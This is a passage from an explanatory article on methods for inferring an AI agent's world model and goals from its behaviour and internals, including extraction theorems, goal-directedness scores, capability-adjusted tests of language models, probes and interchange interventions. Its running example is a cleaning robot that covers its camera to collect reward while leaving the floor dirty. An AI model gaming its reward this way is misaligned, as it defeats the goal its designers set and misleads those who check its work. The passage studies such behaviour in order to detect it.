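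| Steps of training experience | Mean error, goal depth 10 | Mean error, goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.031 |

Longer goals helped much less when the agent had little experience, because they gave a more precise reading of an inaccurate model. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption, but the algorithm still worked. However, each agent was a program that explicitly learned a model of its environment and planned with it. The algorithm used only the agent's choices, but the test does not show how well it would work on an agent trained without such a model.

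The method also needs a system that accepts new goals, so it doesn't work on a robot trained on one fixed reward. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims in its title that the result holds without this assumption.

### What the recovered model leaves out

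Transition probabilities can correct a mistake in a diagram. Suppose designers listed "cover the camera" among the robot's actions but drew the action as affecting the image only through the floor. The recovered model would show that covering the camera removes the dirt from the image while the floor stays dirty.

But these probabilities don't show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. If the robot only ever cleans or does nothing, the floor and the image always match. The probabilities then fit both a diagram in which the floor determines the image and one in which the image determines the floor. Richens and colleagues say this ambiguity affects almost all sets of transition probabilities. In the 2024 method, the experimenter intervenes on the variables separately, which can show the arrow's direction.

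The theorems in both papers recover the real environment because they assume that the agent does well in it. The 2025 paper also covers an agent that acts consistently with its own model, whether or not that model is right. The same algorithm then recovers the agent's model. If a robot wrongly believed that covering the camera increases its reward, this would reveal the mistaken belief, which designers would otherwise have to guess. Both versions show only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses a model to plan.

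Both methods take the action variable as given, so they recover what is on the world's side of the agent boundary but not where the boundary lies. As with the robot's motor fault, the experimenter has to decide before the first test whether the agent's action is the one its program selects or the one that is carried out.

The list of variables or states is also an input. If the list leaves out something like the cloth over the camera, the experimenter never intervenes on it or asks about it, so the recovered model doesn't contain it.

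### Why behaviour does not fix the goal

Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older problems. Planning finds a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and an environment. Their method infers the environment from a policy and a goal.

Behaviour is only one of the three. A constant utility function, under which even the rock in the pipe counted as an agent, fits the behaviour of any system. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that such an explanation makes no false predictions only because it makes no substantial ones.

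Ruling out constant functions doesn't solve the problem, because an error about the agent's goal can cancel an error about its beliefs. With the dog in or the floor scrubbed, the monitor started sending alerts at q = 0.714. A monitor would do this if it assigned dirt a probability of 0.7 when the dog is in and valued both correct calls equally. It would also do this if it assigned a probability of 0.4 and valued a correct alert 2.5 times as much as correct silence. *Math for AI safety* makes the general point that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a model with a goal.

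Further experiments can distinguish these two monitors. The experimenter could dirty the floor with a known probability r and otherwise scrub it, so that the dog no longer affects whether the floor is dirty. The first monitor would start sending alerts when r passed 0.5, and the second when it passed 0.29. But this works only if the monitor believes what it is told about r, so the experimenter has replaced an assumption about the monitor's goal with one about its beliefs.

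### Agents and devices

Measures of goal-directedness avoid part of the problem by assessing how well a goal predicts what a system does. One such measure is the test in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which *Discovering Agents* criticised. The 2018 paper describes a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs and an agent by the function it optimises, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour. It illustrates the method with the movements of an object in a small grid world.

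Suppose an observer thinks a mouse is equally likely to be an agent that goes to the cheese with probability 0.9 or a device that picks a side by tossing a coin. The mouse then goes to the cheese five times in a row. The agent would do this with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and the device with probability 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03, so the observer's probability that the mouse is an agent rises from 0.5 to 0.95.

If the cheese was on the right every time, a device that always goes right would have predicted all five moves perfectly. If the observer had included this device as a third equally likely description, the probability of an agent would have been only 0.36. This probability depends on which descriptions the observer considers and how likely each seemed at first, and Orseau and colleagues call it subjective.

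### Scoring two goals for the cleaning robot

The goal-directedness score of MacDermott and colleagues doesn't require initial probabilities. For a single decision without observations, it predicts that a system with utility U will choose action d with probability

exp(β E[U | d]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′]),

where the sum is over all the available actions d′. The number β represents how strongly the system pursues U, and β = 0 means that it chooses at random. The analyst picks the β that best predicts the system's actual choices. As in the mouse example, the score is the gain in average log-probability over random choice.

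Suppose the robot can clean, cover the camera or do nothing. These actions have expected rewards of 0.8, 1 and 0, and they produce a clean floor with probabilities of 0.8, 0 and 0. We can score a robot that always cleans against each candidate goal.

If the goal is a clean floor, a very large β predicts "clean" with probability close to 1. Random choice gives "clean" a probability of 1/3, so the score is log 1 − log(1/3) = 1.10. If the goal is the reward, the best β is log 4 ≈ 1.39. The three actions then have weights 3.03, 4 and 1, so the predicted probability of cleaning is 3.03 / 8.03 = 0.38 and the score is log 0.38 − log(1/3) ≈ 0.12.

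| What the robot always does | Score for the goal "clean floor" | Score for the goal "reward" |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans | 1.10 | 0.12 |
| Covers the camera | 0.41 | 1.10 |

The score identifies the expected goal in each row. A constant utility function always scores 0, because it gives every action the same predicted probability whatever β is. Multiplying a utility function by a constant doesn't change its score, because β adjusts to compensate.

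The robot that covers the camera scores 0.41 even though it does nothing for the floor, because β can be negative and the score can therefore also be positive when the system predictably avoids the goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a minus sign.

A more serious problem is that the score mixes up goals and beliefs. A robot that wants only the reward but hasn't discovered that it can cover the camera with the cloth will always clean. Its score for the reward is 0.12, which suggests that it barely cares about the reward, yet it would cover the camera as soon as it learned how. An analyst who used the robot's mistaken expectation that covering the camera earns a reward of 0 would give it a score of 1.10.

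An analyst who has no particular goal to test for can use the method to search a family of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues suggest this for a recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in an unknown direction. A larger family makes it more likely that some goal will fit by accident.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The robot's scores support part of this criticism, because the analyst had to supply the actions, their expected results and the candidate goals. But, as with the choice of variables, two analysts who agreed on those inputs would get the same scores.

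### Testing whether language models use their abilities

A system can also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its capabilities towards a goal it has been given.

Suppose a task has two steps, and a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time when given that step alone. If its errors are independent and it uses all its ability, it should complete the whole task 81 per cent of the time. If it completes the task only 60 per cent of the time, a lack of ability doesn't explain the gap. Another model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time and completes the task 49 per cent of the time performs worse, but uses all its ability.

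Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that require combining several capabilities. They found that most of the models were not fully goal-directed. The paper appeared in April 2025, so the finding may not hold for current models.

In such a test, the experimenter gives the model a goal and measures how far the model pursues it. The test could show that "complete the task" is a poor choice for the utility node, but not which utility would be better.

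### Evidence from inside the network

A robot that cleans because it wants a clean floor and one that cleans because it doesn't know about the cloth behave the same way, but their neural networks might differ. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes. A probe is a small model trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The probes test whether information relevant to the goal is present before and after the language model reasons. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

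Causal abstraction offers a way to test whether a network uses the information in its activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a survey, credits Geiger and colleagues with first applying it to AI models and describes their main tool, the interchange intervention. To use this tool, the analyst proposes an algorithm that the network might be following and matches the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. They then copy an activation from one run into another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

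An analyst might propose that the robot's network estimates the reward for cleaning and the reward for covering the camera, then picks the action with the higher estimate. Suppose the robot can reach the camera only when there is a chair under the camera. In a run with the chair, the analyst records the activation that seems to hold the estimate for covering the camera, then inserts it into a run without the chair. If the robot then heads for the camera, and similar swaps also work as predicted, the network probably does use that activation as an estimate of reward. This would be evidence that the robot cares about the reward, even if it had always cleaned until then.

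Richens and Everitt describe a study of a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had learned a representation of the board, which is the state of its environment. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, including for positions outside the training data. In a causal influence diagram, the board would be a chance node.

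Finding a decision or utility node would be harder. The analyst has to propose where the choice happens and what it is for, so the swaps test a diagram someone has already drawn. A complex enough translation can also produce a false match, as with groups of agents. And an internal estimate of reward isn't necessarily what the system values for its own sake. In an actor-critic learner, for example, the critic's predictions guide every action, but the critic is trained to predict accurately. None of these studies identifies a decision or utility node inside a network, and it isn't clear that anyone has.

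### From trained systems to diagrams

No work from 2026 appears to recover an influence diagram from a trained agent, a written description or a program's code. The closest is *CausalXRL* (2026), which learns causal graphs from recordings of trained agents in four simple environments, including the Pong-like game PongDuel and a lunar landing simulator. It takes the state features and actions as given. The paper describes its graphs as readable stand-ins for a policy's behaviour and says they aren't meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning.

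| Method | Input | What it recovers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction from known changes | Policies under interventions on the environment | Causal graph and probabilities of the variables that affect utility | Known decision, variables and utility; low regret; a decision that doesn't affect utility's other causes |
| Extraction from either-or goals | Choices of a goal-conditioned policy | Transition probabilities | Known states and actions; full observation; success at goals with several steps |
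| Inverse reinforcement learning | Policy and model of the environment | A set of goals that fit | Known actions; a link between goals and behaviour |
| Comparison of agents and devices | Observed behaviour | Probability that the system is an agent | A list of descriptions and their initial probabilities |
| Maximum-entropy score | Policy or recorded actions, with a causal model | How well a candidate goal predicts behaviour | Known decisions and candidate goals; correct expectations about actions |
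| Capability-adjusted tests | Performance on tasks and on the abilities they need | How fully a model uses its abilities | A goal supplied by the experimenter |
| Interchange interventions | Activations and a proposed algorithm | Whether parts of the network play the proposed roles | A suitable algorithm and limits on the translation |
| Causal graphs from recordings | States and actions of a trained agent | A readable model of its behaviour | Known state features and actions |
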